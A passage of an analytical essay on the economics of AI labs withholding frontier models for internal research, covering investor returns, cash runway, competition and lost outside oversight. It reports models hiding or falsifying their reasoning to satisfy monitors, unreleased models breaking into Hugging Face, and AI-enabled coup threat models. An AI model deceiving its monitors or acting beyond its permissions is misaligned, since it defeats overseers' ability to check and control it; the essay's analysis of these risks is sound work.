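The last row assumes, more realistically, that Anthropic has to win customers back gradually. It then needs more than twice as much revenue, five years later. Investors who want a 15 percent annual return must get 15 percent more for each year they wait, which doubles the amount over five years.

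A short break would cost much less. If a lab waited six months, as the fictional lab in *AI 2027* does, investors would eventually need to get back about 7 percent more. They could reasonably accept the delay if six months of faster research gave the lab a lasting lead.

Contracts matter as much as customers. To make up for the break, profits after year ten would have to be about 7 percent higher than otherwise in the second row and about 50 percent higher in the third. An investor might believe that withholding a model would raise a lab's long-run profits by 7 percent, but 50 percent is much harder to believe. Anthropic can't easily cancel most of the contracts that account for the difference between the two rows.

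Investors would also have to believe that the lead would last. When Peterson halved the value of everything after year ten, Anthropic needed $2.39 trillion of revenue in year ten, even if it kept selling throughout. If a lab gave up five years of sales to gain a lead and its rivals then caught up, it would have lost that income for nothing.

OpenAI's investors already expect to wait. When Peterson replaced OpenAI's first five years of cash flow with the $278 billion deficit that OpenAI projected for 2026 to 2030, the revenue it needs in year ten rose from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion. OpenAI would still be selling throughout those five years.

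### How long Anthropic's cash would last

A lab with enough cash can stop selling without asking investors first. Anthropic had $131.7 billion before its share sale and has about $250 billion after. The number of years of compute that buys depends on the figure used for compute costs.

| Yearly compute bill | With $131.7 billion | With $250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026: $18 billion | 7.4 years | 14 years |
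| Third quarter of 2026: $39 billion | 3.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Commitments to 2030, less all that are conditional or can be ended: $55 billion | 2.4 years | 4.5 years |
| Average commitments to 2030: $105 billion | 1.3 years | 2.4 years |

The first row overstates Anthropic's independence, because the company's compute bill more than doubled between the first half of the year and the third quarter, and it has signed contracts for far more. The last row is closer to what Anthropic has promised to pay, but wages and other costs reduce that row's figure to roughly two years.

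The third row shows what Anthropic could gain by cutting back if it no longer owed any conditional payments. That is unlikely, but Anthropic could at least end its agreement to rent chips from SpaceXAI. However, a lab withholding a model to speed up its research would want those chips.

The bill will also start below the average and rise over time. Anthropic could probably get through a year without sales comfortably and only then discover that its research had advanced more slowly than it hoped. It would have to ask investors for more money with no current revenue and larger payments ahead.

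### Companies that raised money without selling

Investors have funded AI companies with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, promised to work on one product, a safe superintelligence, and to avoid short-term commercial pressure. It raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a reported valuation of $32 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had released a product. It began selling a service for customising models a few months later.

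Both companies persuaded investors to pay for researchers. Sequoia Capital's 2025 essay *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* grouped them with labs that claimed talent, rather than compute, as their main advantage. Sequoia has invested in Safe Superintelligence, so it has an interest in that view. If AI took over most research, talent would be less of an advantage, and investors might ask such companies how much compute they had.

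They had very little money by the standards of 2026. The $3 billion that Safe Superintelligence had raised by April 2025 would have paid for less than a month of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026. Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the gap was smaller than it looked, because larger labs need much of their compute for customers. But Anthropic's accounts suggest that the gap is large even without that compute, since it spent at least $5.9 billion on research and internal use in six months, about twice what Safe Superintelligence had raised.

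A small company also has to promise its investors much less. If Safe Superintelligence sold nothing for ten years, investors who bought in at a $32 billion valuation would need its expected value at the end to be about $130 billion to earn 15 percent a year. A one-in-twenty chance of reaching $2.6 trillion would be enough. These figures ignore any new shares the company issued.

A lab worth $1.5 trillion that sells nothing for ten years would have to be worth about $6 trillion at the end, averaged across the possible outcomes. If it had a one-in-four chance of winning the race and would otherwise be worthless, it would have to be worth $24 trillion if it won, which is three quarters of what the US economy produces in a year. Some investors believe superintelligence would be worth that much, but there may not be enough of them to supply $100 billion a year.

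The research-only companies show that investors will wait for sales when the sums are small and the company has never sold anything. But a large lab would already have revenue, so its investors could see exactly what they would give up if it stopped selling.

### Labs inside larger companies

Google, Meta and SpaceX can pay for AI research with money from their other businesses, but Yeni Şafak reported that Anthropic told investors it gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI. Alphabet, Google's parent, has made more than $100 billion in net profit in each of the past two full years, about eight times the annual cost of Anthropic's research and internal compute at its early 2026 rate. Google could also withhold its best model from sale and still profit by using it to improve search results or sell advertisements.

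But even these companies are asking investors for more money. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and Meta was seeking funds for data centres in the autumn. Advertising can no longer comfortably cover the cost of building for the whole company, including cloud customers. A parent company that wanted only a research lab would need much less.

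Shareholders have limited formal power over such decisions. Alphabet's founders hold a majority of its votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's. But other shareholders can sell their shares, which pushes down the price. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day in October 2022, after it told investors that it would keep increasing its spending, much of it on virtual reality. Two weeks later it announced 11,000 job cuts. Shareholders could not have forced Zuckerberg to make them, but a low share price makes it harder to pay staff in shares and to raise money.

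SpaceX's position is odder because part of its AI income comes from a rival. Anthropic's payments for chips would cover much of the cost of SpaceX's own models. If Anthropic stopped selling Claude and cancelled the agreement, SpaceX would still have a lot of chips but one fewer customer able to pay for them.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus describes automated research as both the company's plan and a danger. In thezvi's reading, the company claims it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warns that models trained by other models could inherit flaws that are hard to detect, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to test them properly. Wharton professor David Hsu told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting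 that capability could outpace safety.

In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors. On the day the shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anyone who bought shares after that had public warning that models might be delayed. But Anthropic has not told investors that it might stop selling altogether.

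Anthropic's shareholders could do little to stop the company from ending sales. Seven founders jointly control a share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, Mint reported, and a separate trust will be able to appoint most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh its mission against profit. The directors could probably defend withholding a model for safety more easily than withholding it to save chips for research. With two years of cash, they could also ignore a falling share price for a while, although it would hurt employees who are paid partly in shares.

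### How investors priced Anthropic

Before the sale, the valuation investors discussed fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion by late October, as quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145 percent to about 45 percent. The slowdown was probably not the only cause, because shares in chip makers and cloud companies fell as well.

Demand was stronger than this suggested. Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November it sold 980 million at $83 (Israel National News, *From record IPO to market surge* (2026)). Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion of the proceeds, according to Hindustan Times. The banks that ran the sale also had an option to buy another 147 million shares, which could raise up to $12.2 billion more.

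Trading began on 19 November, which completed the listing, and the price moved sharply over the next two weeks.

| Date | Share price |
|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | about $97 |
| 24 November, close | below $83 |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 |
| 1 December, close | $110.76 |
| 3 December, during trading | $121.04 |

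*Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (finanzen.at, 2026) reports the fall below the offer price. At $121 a share, Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion, more than the highest valuation Peterson tested. At $2 trillion, it would need $3.12 trillion of revenue in year ten under his main assumptions, or $820 billion under his most favorable ones. *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* (MarketBeat) cites another analysis that put the required revenue at roughly $1 trillion within a decade.

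Analysts disagreed widely about the right price for Anthropic's shares. Morningstar's estimate was $92 and depended on Anthropic sustaining rapid growth, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026), while Arete Research set a target of $300. Sales growth is central to all such estimates, so analysts would have almost nothing to measure if the company stopped selling.

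The share movement most relevant to this question came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and might postpone it again. The shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models' abilities to projects such as alignment.

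MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists the delay as bad news and offers two other explanations for the rise. An analyst had estimated that Anthropic's run rate could approach $89.1 billion by December, and the company was about to join a widely followed share index, which obliges some funds to buy its shares. The delay also didn't affect the models Anthropic was already selling. At most, the day's trading shows that investors will tolerate a six-week delay from a lab whose revenue is still growing.

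They had some reason to think that Anthropic could make up the time. A few weeks earlier, METR had used Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews to estimate that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. It attributed much of the gain to help from AI.

### Lenders and OpenAI's unfinished round

Lenders have less reason than shareholders to fund a lab without sales. If Anthropic came to dominate the industry, its shareholders would gain enormously, but its lenders would earn only the agreed interest. If it failed, both could lose their money. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its riskier debt yields about 8.5 percent. At that rate, borrowing $100 billion would cost $8.5 billion a year in interest, which a lab without customers would have to pay from savings or further borrowing.

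A lab can still borrow against its chips, which the lender can take and rent to someone else if the lab defaults. But the chips would lose value if AI companies were generally short of money, which is when the lender would need to sell them. The International Monetary Fund has warned of a situation like this, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and the revenue meant to cover them never arrives.

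Investors became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. US share indexes were at seven-month lows on the day Anthropic began trading (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Gavin Ezekowitz, the chief investment officer of BFA Global Investors, thought the market was moving on from funding "compute at any cost" and would now judge companies by what the compute produced (Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). A lab could argue that its compute produces better algorithms, but outsiders would find that much harder to check than a sales figure.

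The change affected OpenAI most. In March it secured commitments of $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In the autumn it sought at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to $15–20 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). By 6 November it had received $11 billion from investors including Coatue, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX. It was also working with banks to raise money from wealthy individuals and small investors. A week later, CNBC put the total at $15 billion.

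Investors still had confidence in OpenAI, since the new price of $1.25 trillion was 47 percent above the March valuation, but they were less willing to supply as much cash as it wanted. Anthropic raised at least seven times as much as OpenAI did in the same month. This was partly because Anthropic's sale was public and so reached far more buyers than a private one, but Anthropic could also show that its revenue nearly covered its costs.

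If OpenAI completes the full $20 billion round, the money will cover a little over five months of its expected cash burn in 2026, or about three months if it had no customers.

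## Whether rivals let a lab hold its best models back

A lab that keeps its best model for research can still earn money by selling its second-best. Customers will pay for the second-best model only while it does something rivals' models can't, or does the same work for less money. Competition can therefore push a lab to release its best model even when it has patient investors and plenty of cash. In 2026, labs held back several models even though competitors were close behind.

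### How far behind the others are

Open-weight models are the weakest competition that a lab's released models must beat. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

The lag may be longer than four months. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In April 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, just above the eight-month-old GPT-5 and below Google's five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Tech Jack Solutions points out that these comparisons leave out models the labs haven't published,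 so open models are probably further behind what the labs use themselves.

Another index gives a shorter lag. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Many customers also don't need the best model available. By August, open models could do many of the coding tasks that had produced Anthropic's growth, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

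Closed rivals are closer still. The table shows successive high scores among the models in Epoch AI's data.

| Released | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
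| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

The lead changed four times between mid-November and early March. Google led twice, for 23 and 14 days. Most of the differences between the leading scores are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so OpenAI and Google were roughly level for the whole period.

The apparent leader in the AI market changed almost as fast. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each looked like the leader at some point between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He was explaining why a six-week delay at Anthropic was a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to stress how close the labs were,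 but Epoch AI's scores support his claim.

### How long a lab can hold a model

Suppose a lab finishes a new model every three months, and its nearest rival takes five months to match each one. The lab puts model A on sale on 1 January and finishes model B on 1 April. If it keeps B for research, customers still have a reason to buy A until 1 June, when the rival releases something as good. The lab can therefore hold B back for two months, which is its five-month lead minus the three months between models.

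| Lead over the nearest rival | Rival matches model A | Time the lab can hold model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 March | None |
| 4 months | 1 May | 1 month |
| 6 months | 1 July | 3 months |
| 12 months | 1 January | 9 months |

A lab with a two-month lead loses its advantage a month before B is ready, and has to release B immediately to regain it. With a four-month lead, the lab gets one month of exclusive use of B.

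A lab could hold a model back for longer by using it for research. If B makes the lab's research 50 percent faster, model C takes two months instead of three. In the five-month example, C is ready on 1 June, when the lab has to start selling B. The lab could then keep C for itself and always sell the model one generation behind. As its research accelerated, it would finish models faster than its rivals could match them, and it could hold each one back for longer than the last.

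The example assumes that rivals sell everything they have. A rival with an unreleased model of its own can release it at any time and force the lab to stop holding back. If two labs hold back models of similar quality, each has a reason to release first, because doing so can take customers from the other.

But customers don't choose models by index score alone. Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in spring 2026, even though its new models scored below rivals' models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 when it came out on 5 February, slightly below the OpenAI model released the same day. Opus 4.7 followed in April at 156.2, below models that Google and OpenAI already had on sale.

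PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) says that customers have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software, and that it stays there when the model changes. PitchBook expects half of a lead on benchmarks to disappear within six to twelve months, while the cost of switching remains. A lab with a product like that could hold its best model back for longer than the example suggests. But it would be relying on customers to stay, and Axios found that several large companies were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch.

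### Claude Mythos, February to June 2026

Anthropic tested the arrangement on a large scale with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic offered the model by invitation to about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and only for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic said it wanted to give defenders a head start before attackers had anything similar.

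In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. It estimated that many other companies might have models of the same class within six to twelve months (eido-askayo, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*). It also released Claude Fable 5 to paying customers. Fable 5 has abilities of the same class but passes risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 (Sureka, *Anthropic expands Mythos-class model access with Claude Fable 5*).

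Anthropic began holding Mythos back before the public knew the model existed. Amodei wrote in October that the hold lasted from February to June and that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview and reported large productivity gains.

If exclusive use of a model sped up a lab's research enough, holding the model back should increase the lab's lead. According to Amodei, Anthropic had nearly exclusive use of a model for about four months and ended up with a smaller lead than it might have had. He may have meant only its lead in the products it sold, and he had an interest in describing the delay as a sacrifice. Even so, his account doesn't support the view that labs already gain more than they lose by holding models back.

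Anthropic kept its strongest model off general sale for four months with no visible harm to its finances. Its revenue run rate was about $14 billion in February, more than $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May, when it raised a record $65 billion, according to Particle News.

But the money came from the models Anthropic was selling. It released Opus 4.7 during the hold, so customers were getting something new. It also had more demand than compute, and a stronger model would not have given it more chips to serve customers. A stronger model might have let Anthropic charge more, so the hold probably cost it some revenue, which doesn't show in the growth.

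Investors knew about Mythos and could expect it to go on sale once the safeguards were ready. Some may have paid more for their shares because of it. They would have had to judge the company quite differently if it had announced that it would never sell the model, or that it planned to use the model against its own customers.

### The slower third quarter

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. In *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) inferred from the quarterly totals that monthly revenue barely rose between July and September.

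Withholding Mythos doesn't seem to have held back Anthropic's sales, which grew fastest while the company kept the model to itself. Growth slowed after a version of it went on sale. The US government complicated the comparison by forcing Fable 5 off the market within days of its launch, and had still not lifted the restriction on 26 June.

Price cuts explain only a little of the slowdown. Nolan reports that lower prices for new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been roughly 52 percent instead of 47.

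thezvi puts more weight on quality. Customers disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO* also mentions cheaper Chinese models, and a shift by Meta and Microsoft, both large customers, towards tools they had built themselves.

If thezvi is right, the third quarter shows how quickly rivals can hurt a lab whose products fall behind. Anthropic's growth fell by two thirds even though it was selling its newest Opus models that summer. A lab that sold only older models would be choosing to fall behind.

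Anthropic did turn away some sales to developers who were distilling Claude. It told investors that these sales had supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, and that it had cut them back materially in the third quarter. If that share applied to the second quarter, Anthropic gave up at most about $800 million. Its reason isn't public, but the cutback made Claude harder to copy. This is the closest any lab came in 2026 to refusing sales to protect its lead, and Anthropic did it without withdrawing a model.

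### Government orders and safety holds

The government caused two of the year's holds. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. Fortune (2026) wrote that investors now had to consider whether Washington could shut down the company's flagship product overnight.

Two weeks later, the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. On the same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said the limit was temporary and expected a wider release within weeks. With both leading labs restricted, neither could use its newest model to take many customers from the other. A government can therefore reduce the pressure that rivals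 put on each other to release their best models, but only among the labs it controls.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but blocked ordinary customers from using its most advanced hacking abilities. Astra was the first model OpenAI had classed as reaching the "Critical" level of cyber risk, and the company planned to give the full abilities only to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Holding back one ability costs much less than holding back a whole model, because most customers never use that ability. OpenAI's revenue grew by about half that quarter, though Astra was on sale for less than a month of it.

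OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra entirely, halting the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. It said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The extent of OpenAI's internal use of the model is not public. In the following weeks, the company kept selling GPT-6 Astra and raising money. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, which suggests that a lab can skip a release without losing much if the next model is about two months away.

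OpenAI and Anthropic also have unreleased models that do mathematics. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that one OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of proofs, and that a mathematician at Anthropic used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. OpenAI published its proofs in October, which brought it attention but no known income. This mathematical work is the clearest public example of a lab using a withheld model for something other than safety tests, though neither company has said it withheld its model for that purpose.

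On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed the general release of some frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. Smaller internal research would continue, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The postponement was in addition to the delay in training its next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling such setbacks "costly delays", but the company gave no figure.

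Tech Trenches is sceptical because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, so its latest products were already on sale. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances have sometimes forced its decisions.

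### The debate over keeping future models internal

Some employees want the labs to go much further. Mills, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale and were struggling to make them safe enough. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, or whether to train new ones at all. Researchers told her that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

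Neither company has adopted such a policy. OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased, which supports Anthropic's argument.

Business Today describes a compromise under discussion in which customers would use the models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. The labs would still have something to sell, though it would be closer to the models' output than to direct access.

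The employees' reasons for withholding a model differ from those in most forecasts, and this affects how long a lab could keep withholding it. A lab that keeps a model to speed up its research can start selling it when rivals catch up, but one that considers the model too dangerous to sell would lose its customers unless its rivals held back too.

Rivals might not let a lab hold its best models back. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claims that the last one leads an index of coding agents. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds. The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead, PC Gamer reported. Even if all the American labs held back together, they would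 still face competition from Chinese labs, which Amodei thinks are rarely more than six to twelve months behind.

Amodei wants Congress to slow all the American labs at once. His proposed law would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own, with safety work exempt. A rule like this would give labs less commercial reason to withhold a new model, because they would gain little by keeping it from customers while they couldn't use it for research.

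### Falling prices and lost customers

Competition also lowers the price of the models labs do sell. The average price of a paid token on OpenRouter fell by 83 percent between early January and mid-November 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*.

Some people conclude that selling access to models will soon not be worthwhile. If several labs offer equally good models, competition for customers can push the price down until it barely covers the cost of inference. A lab selling at that price would earn almost nothing to spend on research, so it would lose little by turning customers away and using the chips itself.

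The OpenRouter figures also support the opposite view. Customers bought 44 times as many tokens, so their total spending rose 7.6-fold even though each token cost much less. Some of the fall in the average price probably came from customers switching to cheaper models. Chinese labs supplied nearly three quarters of OpenRouter's tokens by early December.

The prices of the best models have fallen much less. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, it charged $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, 20 percent less than for the previous version, according to HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*.

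Price competition hurts a lab most if it sells only its second-best model, because customers can replace that model most cheaply. A withheld model also loses value before it reaches the market. If open models take four months to match it and the lab holds it back for three, the lab can charge a high price for only one month. A lab that plans to sell its best model eventually therefore has a strong reason to sell it early.

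Those who think labs should keep selling also warn that customers who leave won't come back. How true this is depends on how hard it is to switch. When switching is easy, customers leave soon after a rival offers something better, but a still better model can win them back. When it is hard, most will put up with an older model for a few months, but the few who leave are difficult to win back. Holding a model back briefly is therefore safest for a lab whose customers find it hard to switch, but if that lab holds the model back for long, it could lose its customers for good.

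Customers do seem to return, or at least start spending more again, judging by Anthropic's autumn. It released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of October its run rate was about a fifth higher than its third-quarter average. In early December, thezvi still preferred Opus 5.5 for most work (*AI #197*), even though OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was newer. Meta and Microsoft will be harder to win back because they have already paid to build their own replacement tools.

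## What is lost when a lab no longer needs customers

When a lab sells access to a model, anyone who pays can find out what it does. Safety researchers, journalists and competitors all learn from using it, and the lab has little control over what they publish. The public gets this information only because the lab wants the money. A lab that no longer needed customers could withhold it, which worried many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed. Their most common concerns were that power would become concentrated and that AI would speed up progress in secret.

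### What customers do for everyone else

Most outside testing depends on labs releasing their models. Epoch AI could show that OpenAI and Google were roughly level in early 2026 because it had scores for the models they were selling. If both had kept their best models internal, Epoch's index would have ranked their second-best ones, and nobody outside the labs could have told how far those were behind the best.

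Customers also find faults that a developer's own tests miss. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, warns that a company may discover an internal model's abilities and flaws mainly by using it. A lab's staff use models mostly for programming and research, so they would try fewer things than customers do and find fewer faults.

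Outsiders can also use sales figures to judge how useful a model is. By 2026, businesses were spending far more on Claude than a year earlier, so outsiders could tell, without testing it, that it had become much more useful. A lab can't easily persuade thousands of companies to keep paying for a model that doesn't work, so sales are harder to skew than benchmark results, which the lab can select to flatter its model.

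California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to a third party, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In it, a large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. A lab that keeps the model to itself doesn't have to publish this report.

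Customers and investors can also leave without proving that a lab has done anything wrong, so a lab that needs their money has to care why they are unhappy. At Anthropic, where the founders control just over half the votes, investors have less power than customers, but they can still refuse to buy more shares.

The table shows what would remain of these checks if a lab stopped selling access altogether.

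| Check | Lab sells nothing | Lab sells only output | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders test the model | No | No | Only those the government admits |
| Users find faults | Staff only | Buyers find faults in the product | Staff and officials |
| Income shows what the model can do | No | Partly | Partly, if the budget is public |
| Release triggers a public safety report | No | No | Probably, with parts removed |
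| Unhappy buyers can leave | No buyers, but investors can | Yes | One buyer, which can also give orders |

A lab that sells only what its models produce still faces pressure from buyers, but those buyers learn little about the models. For example, a hospital that buys a drug learns whether the drug works but almost nothing about the model that designed it.

If a government pays the lab and uses its model, the government probably counts as a third party under SB 53, so the lab would have to publish a report. But the lab could leave out of it whatever national security required, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The public might therefore learn little from the published report.

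If a lab kept its best model and sold older ones, all these checks would still apply to the older models, but outsiders would learn about the lab's progress late. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. With automated research, the same delay would matter more because the lab would make more progress in that time.

### Progress that outsiders cannot see

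Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a short summary of a longer report, warns that the most capable models may be used only inside the companies that made them. The full report explains why a company might run such a model with weaker safeguards than it would put on a product.

Companies already experiment with "helpful-only" models, which obey every request, including harmful ones. An internal model also needs wide permissions to be useful in research. It might read the company's code, run experiments on the company's chips and write the software that trains the next model. If something goes wrong, no customer sees it, so the company has less reason to spend time on prevention.

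Stix and colleagues give an example of how fast such a company might move. Suppose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and AI raises this to nine times. The company then makes a normal year's progress in six months, because two threefold improvements multiply to nine. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but by the measure in *AI 2027* it doubles the pace. Tripling the pace would mean a 27-fold improvement each year, with a normal year's progress taking four months.

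Outsiders who judged AI by the models on sale would then underestimate it more and more. Until now, they have also been able to watch for large purchases of chips. But if better algorithms alone were enough, a lab could make enormous progress with the chips it already had, and outsiders would see no unusual construction or chip orders.

This part of the argument depends on whether algorithms can replace bought chips, which the evidence doesn't settle. If they can't, a lab that is speeding up will have to keep ordering chips, and its suppliers and lenders will know about the orders. A large lab would also attract attention if it turned its customers away. It could hide its progress more easily by selling ordinary models and keeping the best one for itself, which is what most forecasts that labs will withhold models describe.

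Insiders are another source of information. Some researchers in the interview study expected them to leak important milestones, and in November 2026 more than two dozen people told Axios about the labs' unreleased models. But automation weakens this check too, because a lab whose AI does most of the research employs fewer people who understand the work and could warn others about it, even if the lab still has many customers.

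### What a small group could do with an exclusive model

Stix and colleagues also worry about what people could do with a model that works as intended. A company with an unmatched model could enter almost any industry and outcompete firms that depend on human workers. It might also acquire capabilities that mainly states have today, such as advanced cyberweapons and large-scale intelligence analysis, without answering to voters or courts as a government does.

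At the extreme, a few people might use the model to take over a government, a risk examined in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. AI that could do their work would make their refusal matter less.

They identify three conditions that would make such a coup easier. AI systems might be loyal to the head of an institution instead of to its rules, someone might build a secret loyalty into them, or a small group might have exclusive access to the most useful abilities, such as hacking and military planning. Withholding a lab's best model contributes most directly to the third condition. While the lab sells that model, the army and other companies can use it to defend themselves.

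Stix and colleagues give the example of an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted use of their company's newest model. They may begin with ordinary business goals and only gradually start using the model to gain influence. Later they could hack automated weapons or secretly develop new ones, and an ordinary investigation might find little, because they would need few accomplices.

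A company could also gain lasting power without breaking the law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a company with a temporary lead might file patents on an unprecedented scale or use its influence to shape regulation in its favour. A lab that made its money by selling its output would want patents anyway. Patents are public, so other people could at least see the filings and object.

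The coup scenarios describe what might be possible, but they don't establish how likely it is. They depend on one lab's model being far ahead of the others and on armed forces that the model could hack or replace. In 2026 the leading labs were rarely more than a few months apart, and the US government still had enough power over them to force Anthropic to take two models offline.

Wide release is also dangerous because it gives criminals and hostile states the same abilities. A lab worried about both dangers could give a model to several outside bodies, such as government agencies and auditors, without selling it to everyone. Those bodies could check what the lab was doing with the model, as long as they did not depend on the lab for money or permission.

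### How far a lab resembles an oil state

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future economy run by AI with states that depend on oil. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because people can threaten the organisations' hold on power. An oil state gets most of its money from oil, so it gains less from schools and courts that make its citizens more productive.

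Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect once it can replace most workers. States would get their revenue from taxes on AI companies and would earn little from educating people. They think the sign to watch for is a change in where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

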